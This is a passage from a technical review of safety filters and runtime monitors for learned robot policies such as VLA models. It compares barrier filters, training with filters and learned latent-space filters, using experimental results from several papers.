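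Average success hardly changed, staying within five points of the unfiltered policy as predicted. But with this number of trials, the true difference could be about ten points in either direction. The evidence against the barrier filter is stronger, because the gap in the sorting task, 80% against 43%, is unlikely to be chance with 30 trials each. PACS doesn't necessarily make the robot slow. With nobody nearby, the robot finished sorting in 21.7 seconds with PACS and 25.2 with the standard controller, because PACS plans the fastest motion the joint limits allow.

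### When a stop is not enough

RAIL reduced task success in clutter, while PACS hardly affected it around moving people. The tasks explain part of this difference. If a filter changes only the arm's speed, an arm that stops for a person can usually continue once the person moves away, but an arm that stops for a box will stay stopped.

A new sample from the policy may give the robot a way round the obstacle, as it did in the RAIL tests, but only if the policy has learned another route. A barrier filter that steers the robot away can also bring it to a standstill at the obstacle. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore keeps the barrier as a hard constraint but adds a preference for actions that lead round the obstacle and back to the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* instead uses more varied demonstrations to prepare the policy for interventions.

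In some tasks, stopping can do harm. An arm that halts while pouring from a kettle keeps pouring, and one that stops while pressing on a trapped hand may keep pressing. The energy limits of Thumm and colleagues cover only the initial impact, so they added a force sensor at the gripper and a reaction that limits the lasting pressure within 0.1 seconds. For tasks like these, the designer has to choose a different safe state, such as the kettle upright or the gripper withdrawn, and verify a motion that leads there.

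Robots that balance have a more basic problem, because a walking robot that freezes in mid-step can fall on someone. IEEE (2025) reports that most existing robot standards are written for machines fixed in place or stable when still. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a draft under committee review, is meant to cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. The induction proof still works for such a robot if every failsafe plan ends in a stance the robot can hold. The designer then has to verify the balance controller as well, since the robot depends on it even when standing still.

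## Training policies to work under a filter

Most of the filters described so far correct a policy that was trained without them. Designers can also change the training, either by collecting demonstrations that prepare the policy for corrections or by applying the filter while the policy learns. Some researchers instead try to train a policy that is safe enough to run without a filter.

### How corrections add up over an episode

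Each correction affects the current action and every later state, so a filtered robot can drift further from the demonstrations as an episode goes on.

Filter-induced covariate shift is the difference between the distribution of states in the demonstrations and the distribution of states the policy visits when it runs under the filter. The policy learned from the demonstration states, but its success depends on what it does in those it visits under the filter.

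*Intervention-Robust VLA* proves a condition under which extra demonstrations reduce this shift. Suppose the new demonstrations have state distribution V and make up a share β of the training data, so that the whole dataset has distribution M = (1 − β)D + βV. If V is closer to F than D is, in total variation distance, then M is also closer to F than D is, for any β above zero. The proof starts from M − F = (1 − β)(D − F) + β(V − F). By the triangle inequality,

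TV(M, F) ≤ (1 − β) TV(D, F) + β TV(V, F) < TV(D, F)

Nobody can check the premise when recording the demonstrations, because F depends on the policy, the filter and the obstacles, and the robot has not yet run with them. F also changes with training, although the proposition treats it as fixed. A retrained policy proposes different actions, so the filter makes different corrections and the robot visits different states.

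The premise is also stronger than necessary. Suppose a filtered robot spends half its time on the direct route and half on a detour. Demonstrations of the direct route alone are as far from F as demonstrations of the detour alone, so the premise fails. Yet an equal mixture of the two matches F perfectly. The proposition therefore gives a reason to record detours but doesn't identify which ones.

### Varied demonstrations on a real arm

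*Intervention-Robust VLA* presents InteR-VLA, a method that uses a fixed number of demonstrations to show different ways of doing the task. The researchers tested it with the VLSA barrier filter on a real Franka arm, using two VLA models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. The tasks were putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. In every trial an obstacle blocked the shortest path.

For each task, every policy trained on the same 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more of one kind:

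- Ordinary demonstrations took the direct path. Obstacles stood in the scene but not in the way.
- Varied demonstrations took curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right, with no obstacle present.
- Avoidance demonstrations went over, left of or right of an obstacle that blocked the path.

Each figure in the table comes from 20 trials.

| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5: sponge | π0.5: drawer | GR00T: sponge | GR00T: drawer |
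|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter: task success | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary, no filter: safe success | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without a filter, the policies trained on ordinary demonstrations collided in every trial. With the filter, none of the 240 trials had a collision, so task success and safe success are the same in the last three rows. The VLSA filter did much worse on SafeLIBERO, where the robot still collided in more than a quarter of episodes when the gripper was free to turn. The real scenes were probably easier because each had only one obstacle to locate.

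Across both tasks, the filter reduced π0.5's successes from 15 in 40 trials to 2. GR00T N1.5's successes fell from 21 to 16, a difference that could be chance, and it did slightly better with the filter on the sponge task. How much a filter reduces task success therefore depends on the policy as well as the filter. When trained on varied demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 28 trials and GR00T N1.5 in 29. Avoidance demonstrations raised both to 33, but this further gain could also be chance.

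The varied demonstrations did nearly as well, even though collecting them did not require knowing what the obstacle would be. With obstacles of unfamiliar size, type or position, both kinds of new data beat ordinary demonstrations by at least 20 points in every setting. When two obstacles blocked the path to the basket, or a gooseneck-shaped object blocked the path to the drawer, π0.5 succeeded in at least 55% of trials with either kind of new data, compared with 0% and 5% with ordinary data.

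Further tests with π0.5 suggest that variety matters more than quantity. Success on the sponge task rose as demonstrators used one, two and then three ways around the obstacle, with the number of demonstrations held constant. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, avoidance data gave 60% safe success and varied data 50%, both far above the 5% that ordinary data gave. Avoidance data from one task also helped on another. A policy trained on 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations and 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials, compared with 5% for a policy trained on ordinary data alone.

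These results fit the proposition but don't test it directly, since they are success rates, not distances between state distributions. They do show that if the policy can continue from a detour, a filter can work well with a VLA model without confining the arm to its planned path the way PACS does.

The retrained π0.5 still needed the filter. On the sponge task with the filter off, it avoided collisions with familiar obstacles in 80% of trials after training on varied demonstrations and in 65% after training on avoidance demonstrations. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. The varied demonstrations included no blocking obstacles, yet the policy trained on them did at least as well as the one trained to avoid obstacles, so some of these safe trials may have come from curved paths that happened to miss the obstacle.

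### Demonstrations that start from trouble

Varied demonstrations depend on people guessing where a filter might push the robot. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) presents a method, MPC-SafeGIL, that computes where to push it. The method disturbs an expert controller as it performs the task in simulation, steering the robot towards obstacles. The dataset records the expert's own command at each moment, without the disturbance, so the policy learns to recover rather than to steer towards obstacles.

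To find the worst disturbance, the software simulates hundreds of random command sequences from the current state and averages those that stay furthest from failure. The disturbance then pushes the robot in the direction opposite to the first command of that average, with a strength that varies at random up to a chosen maximum. For control-affine robots, Qiu and colleagues reduce the contest between the controller and the disturbance to a search for the safest commands of size up to ū − d̄, where ū is the maximum size of a command and d̄ is the maximum size of a disturbance.

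On a simulated four-legged robot, policies trained with a maximum disturbance of 30% of the command range collided in 37% of runs, compared with 19% when the maximum was 70%. A disturbance that is too strong pushes the robot into states from which even the expert cannot recover, which makes the demonstrations less useful. Random noise did not help in this test, although it helped a simulated racing car.

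On a small physical drone, a policy trained with disturbances completed 9 of 12 flights past obstacles, compared with 3 of 12 for a policy trained by ordinary imitation. The imitation policy often backed away from an obstacle correctly but kept flying backwards after the way ahead was clear. Its training data contained few states in which the drone moved backwards. A barrier filter can cause the same problem by pushing a robot into states that are rare in its policy's training data.

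Qiu and colleagues also ran the racing policies with a predictive safety filter. The filter reduced collisions for both kinds of training, but the policy trained with disturbances collided less without the filter than the ordinary policy did with it. If a policy drives towards the edge of the track too fast, the filter may intervene too late. But this evidence comes from small regression networks and scripted experts. To train a VLA model this way from people operating a real arm, someone would have to disturb the arm safely while the operator steers it.

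### Putting the correction inside the training loss

Ma and colleagues built ActSafeGuard to keep policies such as π0.5 and Fast-WAM within joint limits. It applies the same correction during training and use. Each limit has the form aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, where x is the action chunk the policy is generating.

Sampling starts from noise that already satisfies the limits. At each flow step the network proposes a change d, and the software multiplies it by a factor s:

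s = min(1, α), where α is the smallest value of (bᵢ − aᵢ·x)/(aᵢ·d) over all limits that d moves towards

If the full step stays within the limits, s is 1 and the step is unchanged. Otherwise, the step ends where it first meets a limit. Every partly formed chunk therefore satisfies the limits, and so does the finished one.

During training, the software compares the shortened step sd with the step that would lead to the demonstrated actions. To adjust the network, the learning algorithm has to know how a small change in d changes the shortened step. When limit a is the one that stops the step, the answer is the matrix

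α(I − d aᵀ/(a·d))

Suppose a joint limit is 0.2 units ahead and the network proposes the step (0.4, 0.1), where the first number measures movement towards the limit and the second measures movement along it. The filter shortens the step to (0.2, 0.05). Doubling the proposal to (0.8, 0.2) gives the same shortened step, but turning it to (0.4, 0.2) gives (0.2, 0.1), which ends further along the limit. Training can therefore change the direction of an unsafe step so that the shortened step ends closer to the demonstrated actions.

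However, multiplying the matrix by d gives zero, so the gradient does not push the network to shorten an overlong step. The loss is the same whether the step ends just past the limit or far past it. The network might therefore keep proposing steps that are safe only after correction.

Ma and colleagues tested how much the gradient matters by treating s as a fixed number during training while still applying it. Both versions stayed within the limits on every step. When π0.5 placed a shoe under joint and speed limits, task success fell from 98% to 3% without the full gradient. When it placed a cup under joint limits alone, success fell only from 97% to 95%. The gradient may have mattered more in the shoe task because, with speed limits, the software scales all the planned positions of a joint together, so one violation shortens the step for the whole sequence.

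ActSafeGuard's overall gain over simpler filters was smaller. Averaged over four tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 75% of episodes without a filter, about 77% when the software clipped the finished chunk to the limits, and 80% to 82% with ActSafeGuard. Fast-WAM succeeded in 83% without a filter, 80% to 82% with clipping, and 82% to 83% with ActSafeGuard. Each average covers 400 episodes, so the differences between ActSafeGuard and clipping could be due to chance. On Fast-WAM, ActSafeGuard had a clearer advantage over projection at every flow step, which succeeded in about 76% of episodes.

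Simple clipping did little harm here, whereas the barrier filter in the InteR-VLA tests almost stopped π0.5 from completing its tasks. The size of the corrections probably explains the difference. Clipping usually made only small corrections because the demonstrations already lay within the joint limits, but avoiding an obstacle on the direct path requires a detour that ordinary demonstrations don't contain.

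### Learning from yes-or-no answers

ActSafeGuard needs a formula for each limit. For an arm among obstacles, it is hard to write a formula for the combinations of joint angles that avoid collisions, but collision-checking software can test any single combination. *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to this case. A binary feasibility oracle is a check, like this one, that returns only yes or no.

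The software shortens a step by testing evenly spaced points along it. If one fails, the software repeatedly halves the interval between that point and the last safe one to locate the boundary closely. This search replaces the formula for s.

The gradient also requires the direction that points out of the safe region, which the vector a supplied before. The software estimates this direction by testing pairs of points, z + ρu and z − ρu, on opposite sides of a point z near the boundary. If z + ρu is unsafe and z − ρu is safe, u points roughly outwards and gets a positive weight. In the reverse case u gets a negative weight, and if both points are safe or both are unsafe, it gets zero weight. The weighted sum of the directions estimates the outward direction and replaces a in the matrix, and the software needs it only during training.

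In simulation, π0.5 had to move a bottle past another bottle without hitting it or the table.

| | Task success | Safe steps | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, usual starting noise | 13 of 30 | 78% | 0.07 s |
| Unfiltered, starting near the current pose | 0 of 30 | 94% | 0.08 s |
| With correction, s treated as fixed in training | 8 of 30 | 100% | 1.81 s |
| With correction and estimated gradient | 11 of 30 | 100% | 1.35 s |

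The correction removed all violations, but 30 episodes are too few to tell whether it changed task success or whether the estimated gradient helped. Because the method must start from a safe sample, it draws its starting points near the arm's current pose. With these starting points, the unfiltered policy never succeeded, so the correction recovered most of the successes lost by starting there.

Sampling took about 19 times as long as with the unfiltered policy. The scan can also miss a thin obstacle between two test points. Because the correction only shortens a step, it cannot steer around an obstacle. During training, the straight line from a safe starting point to a safe demonstrated action may pass through an obstacle, in which case the network learns from a target path that the correction blocks. Ma and colleagues suggest replacing the straight lines with paths that follow the demonstrated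 route.

### Training a policy to do without a filter

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) fine-tunes a VLA model by reinforcement learning so that the policy itself avoids unsafe behaviour. Each unsafe event, such as a collision or touching a hot stove, adds one to a cost. Training aims to maximise expected reward while keeping the expected total cost per episode within a budget b.

To enforce the budget, the method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the budget and falls when it is below. With a fixed penalty, the designer would have to guess the right trade-off in advance. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, no fixed penalty that met the budget reached as high a success rate as the adaptive multiplier.

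The tests used a mobile robot with an arm in simulated homes that contained hazards such as narrow corners and fragile objects close together. The budget was 20% of the cost at which training settled with FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes for task success alone.

| | Task success: FLaRe | Task success: SafeVLA | Cost per episode: FLaRe | Cost per episode: SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
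| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total cost across the three tasks fell by 84%, and success rose by about three points on average. The safer behaviour also persisted with unfamiliar goals that almost no policy could reach, where SafeVLA had an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe.

But the robot still averaged eight unsafe events per episode in the hardest task, and fifteen when the test changed the colours in the scene. A budget on the average also permits rare episodes with many violations. If the budget b is 2, a policy with no violations in nine episodes and twenty in the tenth is within budget. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to constraints on expected cost in general, and the objection applies even if training works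 perfectly.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate from images how close the robot is to unavoidable failure. Training maximises reward when the estimate puts the robot far from failure and switches to recovery when it is close. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

### Does the policy come to depend on the filter?

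If a filter blocks every dangerous action during training, the policy never experiences the consequences of proposing one. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *CBF-RL* by training policies to steer a simulated robot between obstacles to a goal. They ran each policy in more than 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or safety penalty | – | 51.4% |
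| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only a filter did very well while the filter was on, but with the filter off it did worse than a policy trained with no protection. Adding a penalty to the reward during training largely removed this dependence on the filter. The penalty applies whenever the policy proposes an action that violates the barrier condition, and it grows with the size of the filter's correction. The policy therefore learns to propose safe actions even though the robot never executes the unsafe ones.

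Yang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained with both the filter and the penalty can run without a filter, and they ran one this way on a real humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 0.3 m high. In the navigation test, though, switching the filter off raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The penalty is a good second layer of protection, but these figures don't justify removing the filter.

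Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) acknowledge in *Safety Filtering While Training* that a policy can come to depend on its filter, but argue that this doesn't matter if the filter is always on during use. They are more concerned that a policy trained without the filter will keep pushing against the constraint, which makes the robot's motion jerky. Training a drone controller with the filter made its flight smoother and more accurate.

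Oh and colleagues prove that training a policy under a safety filter need not reduce its performance. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would leave the robot with no way to rule out failure. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every unsafe policy safe. The best return under the filter is therefore the best return of any safe policy, and a learning algorithm does not need a safety term in its reward to find it. *FAITH* (2026) trains policies on this principle with a learned filter.

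The theorem and the navigation results are compatible because the theorem covers only policies that run under the filter they trained with. But the filters on VLA models are far from perfect. When a filter misses an obstacle or cannot find a solution, the robot's safety may depend on the action the policy proposes, and a policy that has learned to rely on the filter may propose a worse action than one trained without it.

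Dependence on a filter is less of a concern for InteR-VLA, whose policies learn from demonstrations without one, so nothing in their training rewards unsafe proposals. ActSafeGuard is more exposed because its loss does not distinguish between small and large overshoots. A penalty on the size of the correction, like the one Yang and colleagues used, would add that distinction. A designer can measure any remaining dependence by switching the filter off in simulation and counting violations.

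## Learned filters for hazards that geometry cannot describe

A robot that lifts an open bag of candy by its closed end is likely to spill the candy. No simple distance function describes this hazard, because the robot has to touch the bag to do its task and the outcome depends on the grip, the speed of the lift and the way the bag folds. The cameras also do not show where the candy lies inside the bag. But a person can easily tell from an image whether candy has spilled. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used such judgements to build a safety filter that works directly from camera images.

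### Building a filter from images

The latent safety filter has four learned parts.

1. The world model predicts the effects of actions. One network, the encoder, turns the current camera images into a latent state z, which is a long list of numbers. Another network predicts the next latent state, z′, for any action a.
2. The failure classifier ℓ(z) is positive for latent states that look safe and negative for those that show a failure. It learns from images that people have labelled.
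3. The value function V(z) estimates the lowest classifier score the robot will encounter from now on if it does its best to avoid failure.
4. The fallback policy chooses the action that leads to the highest value.

The value function should satisfy

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

This is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a latent state in place of positions and speeds. Suppose ℓ is 1 before a spill and −1 after it. If the robot has just jerked the bag upwards and every available action leads to a spill, the value function V is already −1, although no candy has fallen. In a simulated task where the robot could knock over blocks, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. V had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

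In the candy task, the latent state has about 98,000 numbers, far too many to compute the value function on a grid. Reinforcement learning therefore approximates the value function and the fallback policy, using sequences that the world model generates. Training the world model requires recordings of real failures. Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,000 recordings of random motions, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. Collecting failures this way would be unacceptable for tasks where a failure injures someone.

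The filter runs 15 times a second. It predicts the latent state that the policy's action would lead to and allows the action if that state's value is above 0.3. Otherwise, the robot executes the fallback action.

### A careless policy and a careful one

Nakamura and colleagues tested the same filter on two diffusion policies. The weak policy learned from 100 demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed. With an open bag, it spilled candy in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those 4, only one piece fell out. The strong policy learned from 100 careful lifts of an open bag. It dropped one piece in one of 15 trials, both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with a policy that was already safe.

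In these trials, Nakamura and colleagues measured spills but did not report how often the weak policy still lifted the bag under the filter. A filter can prevent spills by stopping the robot from lifting the bag, as the later LatentCBF tests show.

The filter also worked with candy bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. With one of them, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags much like the original ones, but the world model could not predict how they would move.

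### Treating ignorance as a hazard

A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. In one example, a simulated car drove into a forbidden region absent from the training data. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position, so a filter using this prediction would have allowed the move. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore propose UNISafe, a filter that counts high model uncertainty as a failure.

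UNISafe trains several extra networks to predict the next latent state, each as a normal distribution. Its uncertainty measure is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks agree that an outcome is unpredictable, both terms are large and u is small. If each network is confident but they contradict each other, u is large, which suggests that the training data did not cover this action. The filter replaces the classifier score with

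min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the uncertainty threshold and κ a positive constant. The value function then turns negative when every available action leads to a known failure or to high uncertainty. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for help.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results in the table are for a diffusion policy. The hard setting varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks.

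| | No filter | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: safe success | 52% | 42% | 57% |
| Normal: failure | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Normal: incomplete | 4% | 7% | 28% |
| Hard: safe success | 17% | 18% | 38% |
| Hard: failure | 58% | 62% | 31% |
| Hard: incomplete | 25% | 20% | 31% |

In the normal setting, UNISafe reduced failures by 29 percentage points, but safe success rose by only 5 points because most of the prevented failures became unfinished trials. The plain latent filter made the diffusion policy slightly less safe, probably because the world model had learned from recordings of a different policy, trained by reinforcement learning. With that policy, the plain filter reduced failures from 41% to 30%, and UNISafe reduced them to 20%.

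Seo and colleagues also took 50 action sequences that had previously toppled a Jenga tower and replayed them on a real arm. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe still depends on the networks' predictions differing when they are wrong. If all the networks make the same mistake, u stays low and the filter relies on the wrong prediction.

### Why the robot stops lifting the bag

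When a switching filter blocks a robot from lifting a bag, it discards the whole action, including any harmless sideways movement. The fallback is designed only to avoid a spill, not to lift the bag. When the policy regains control, it may propose the same lift, and the filter blocks it again.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced switching with a search for the nearest acceptable action, as in a barrier filter. An action a is acceptable in their LatentCBF method if

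Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α(Q(z, b) − ε)

Here Q(z, a) is the value after taking action a, b is the fallback action, ε is a small safety margin, and α is between 0 and 1. The latent dynamics do not give a quadratic program, so the software scores thousands of sampled actions and picks the acceptable one closest to the policy's action. Scoring 7,600 samples takes about 10 milliseconds.

The original value function is poorly suited to this search, partly because the classifier's score jumps abruptly from safe to failed. This leaves the value function nearly flat elsewhere, so most sampled actions receive similar values until a spill is imminent. LatentCBF adds a training penalty that makes the score change gradually between safe and failed examples, without requiring new labels.

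Second, the value function learns mainly from the cautious fallback policy's actions, and that policy might never grasp the bag. The network would then have little basis for judging a lift or a drag across the table, which are the actions a task policy proposes. Nakamura and colleagues therefore take half of the training sequences from the fallback policy and half from a task policy. In a test that replayed an unsafe lift, the version trained without this mixture moved the arm erratically and spilled candy in 20% of trials. But mixing makes the filter depend on the task policy, so a designer who switches to a very different policy may have to retrain the value function.

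The main hardware test used a diffusion policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grasps, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the smoothness penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switching filter, the robot stalled in every trial where it would otherwise have spilled. LatentCBF instead guided it to a safe grasp in many of these trials. LatentCBF succeeded every time from starting positions where the unfiltered policy always spilled, but in only 40% of trials from positions where the policy's choice of grasp varied, partly because the filter's corrections sometimes took the policy into unfamiliar states.

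### Stating the constraint in words

The latent filters described so far learn one constraint, so a new constraint usually means training a new value function. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, August 2026) presents a single learned filter that takes its constraint as text, such as an instruction to avoid a wine bottle. The value function and fallback policy use the internal representation that π0.5 computes from the images, the text and the state of the arm, so the same scene can have different values under different instructions.

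In 50 simulated scenes, a robot had to move a block to a goal while avoiding the named objects. The filter reduced collisions from 76% of episodes to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. The robot still collided in 46% of episodes when the filter received exact object positions instead of images, so poor vision cannot be the only problem. In a wiping task, the filter reduced collisions only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did better at enforcing the order in which a robot picked up three blocks, which was correct in 80% of episodes. Without the filter, the controller always reached for a wrong block first.

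To check whether the filter followed the text or avoided every object, Tabbara and colleagues steered the robot towards a forbidden object in some runs and a permitted one in others. The robot touched the permitted object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. For objects absent from the filter's training data, these figures were 60% and 52%, so the filter barely distinguished permitted objects from forbidden ones.

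Failures are also hard to label. Tabbara and colleagues trained their filter with distances from the simulator, which do not exist for a hazard like spilling. They also tested whether vision-language models could supply the labels. The best of eleven models recognised only 56.4% of failures, so a filter trained on its labels would learn to treat many failures as safe.

### Recognising danger and choosing an action

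A switching filter must recognise danger and have one good fallback. LatentCBF and the language-conditioned filter must also compare many actions in the same state, which is harder. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (November 2026), discussed in the section on redrawing, the learned scores identified dangerous states well but ranked the policy's candidate chunks barely better than chance.

World models that explicitly predict the future did no better in the same study. With one latent world model, a safe candidate scored better than an unsafe one in about 45% of comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing. Cosmos Policy, which predicts video frames, located disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 mm, compared with an error of 5.8 mm from assuming that the objects would not move.

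The study also measured how accurate a model would need to be, by adding position errors to an exact simulator. With a median error of 2.35 mm, the simulator still detected unsafe chunks almost perfectly, but it picked a safe alternative in only 61% of cases, compared with 100% without added errors and 28% by guessing. An image-based position estimator with a median error of 0.56 mm preserved less of the safety gain than evenly spread random errors of about the same median size, because some of its errors were much larger.

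A learned filter may still choose well in other settings. One of the constraints forbade moving an object by more than 5 mm, so small errors could easily change the answer. Spilling candy may be less sensitive to such errors. LatentCBF also samples from both the task policy and the fallback policy, whose actions may differ from each other more than sixteen chunks sampled from one policy do. Its hardware results show that a value function can guide the choice of action in one well-covered task. But a high detection score is not evidence that it will do so elsewhere, so a designer should separately test how well it ranks actions.

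### Monitors that predict task failure

A monitor estimates whether the policy is about to fail. It does not have to supply a safe action, so a person or another component must respond to its alarm. Task failure is different from a safety violation. A robot can complete its task while exceeding a joint limit, as in the tests of ActSafeGuard, or fail harmlessly by missing the object.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor for diffusion and flow policies that needs no examples of failure. FIPER combines two warning signs. The first is a series of unfamiliar observations. A small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs, and a large mismatch suggests that an observation is new. The second is high entropy in a batch of sampled action chunks. Variance would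 be misleading because a policy that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right has high variance even when the samples for each route agree closely. Entropy stays low as long as the samples form tight clusters.

FIPER raises an alarm only if both signs persist over a short time window. Across five tasks, it caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the maximum episode length. It also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs, so stopping the robot at every alarm would interrupt those runs too.

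*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) is a monitor that can also correct actions. It scores whether the target object is visible, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A network learns to predict the lowest combined score that will occur before the task ends. It trains on about 500 runs per task in a simulated copy of the scene, and around 40% of these runs fail. If the prediction is negative, TAIL-Safe adjusts the action in small steps in the direction that raises the score fastest.

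On a real arm with displaced objects, a flow-matching policy alone succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in all 50 runs of each of two tasks. Ahmed and Begum limit this result to deterministic policies and to changes within the range they simulated, such as object shifts of up to 5 cm. In their comparison, a learned barrier function detected unsafe cases almost perfectly, but following its gradient led to an acceptable action in only 6.9% of cases, because the gradient was nearly zero in most of the unsafe region.

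### What the reachability theorem no longer covers

With the true value function and dynamics, the safety argument is short. If V is above zero, the equation for V implies that some action leads to a next state where V is also above zero. Repeating this choice keeps the robot out of failure forever. The theorem doesn't carry over to a learned filter, because each learned part can break a step of the argument:

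- The encoder may give two bags the same latent state when the candy lies differently inside. One lift may then be safe for the first bag and unsafe for the second, and no function of z can be right about both.
- The world model may predict a safe next state when the real one is unsafe. If it predicts several possible outcomes, the original method averages their values, so a likely good outcome can hide an unlikely spill.
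- The classifier may label a real failure as safe, in which case the filter has no reason to avoid it.
- The learned value may be too high, or the fallback policy may miss the action that would have prevented the failure.

Reinforcement learning also uses a discount factor γ, which adds a smaller error. Training replaces the equation for V with

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

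Suppose failure is unavoidable in n steps, the score is 1 until then, and both the score and the value are −1 from then on. The value now is 1 − 2γⁿ. For γ = 0.99, this is positive whenever the failure is at least 69 steps away, or 4.6 seconds at 15 steps per second. A filter with a threshold of zero would therefore accept a state from which failure is certain. With γ = 0.9999, the final value in Seo and colleagues' manipulation tests, the failure would have to be almost 7,000 steps away, so this error matters much less.

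A safety margin could restore the proof if someone could bound the remaining errors. If the learned value at the real next state is never more than e above the true value, a threshold of e ensures the true value is positive. The robot would also need a fallback that achieves the true value. The threshold of 0.3 in the candy experiments does not come from such a bound. A low average error on test data is not enough, because the proof requires a bound in every state the robot might reach.

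Nakamura and colleagues measured part of this gap on a simulated car, a problem that a grid solver can solve almost exactly. They started the car in 250 states from which the grid-based controller could avoid an obstacle. The latent filter's fallback avoided it from 240 of them, and a learned fallback with access to the car's true state and dynamics avoided it from 246. Some errors therefore remained even with perfect information. No comparable reference solution exists for the candy bag.

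### What calibration can restore

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a threshold with a known error rate, even if the network behind the score is inaccurate. Seo and colleagues used it to set UNISafe's uncertainty threshold. For the Jenga task, they set aside 30 recorded runs and scored each by the uncertainty level that 90% of its steps stayed below. They used the 28th-lowest score as the threshold. If a new run is statistically interchangeable with the 30, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 31, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 3 in 31, or 9.7%.

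This limits false alarms on familiar runs, but not how often the filter misses an unfamiliar action or how often the world model is confident but wrong. Seo and colleagues therefore describe it as an assurance about one component, not the whole system. The interchangeability assumption, called exchangeability, also fails if the objects or lighting change, and it can fail when the filter's own interventions take the robot to states that the calibration runs did not visit.

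FIPER's theorem likewise limits false alarms on successful runs under familiar conditions. However, the 91% detection rate comes from setting a separate threshold for each time step, which the theorem does not cover because a run has many chances to cross a threshold. With a threshold that the theorem does cover, FIPER detected 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. Those successful runs included unfamiliar conditions, and Römer and colleagues used one set of runs for both training and calibration, which the theorem does not strictly allow. With N calibration runs, this kind of ranking argument cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/(N + 1), so the ten runs they used for each real task could support a limit of about 9% at best.

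To limit missed failures, a designer needs examples of failure. With 30 failed runs, the designer could set the alarm at the third-lowest danger score, and the same argument would limit misses to 9.7% of new failures of the same kind. A timely alarm helps only if the fallback works.

Testing the complete system avoids combining the errors of its parts. LatentCBF had no spills in 60 filtered trials, which supports a spill rate below about 5% at 95% confidence. This assumes independent trials with the same robot, policy, type of bag and mix of starting positions. Supporting a rate below 1% would take 299 trials without a spill.

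## The case for a separate verifiable check over a learned agent

In every system covered in the preceding sections, the policy tries to complete the task and a separate filter keeps the robot within a constraint. Engineers divided the work this way on aircraft long before robots learned from demonstrations, and some researchers now propose doing the same for software agents that shop online or give advice.

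### From aircraft to learned policies

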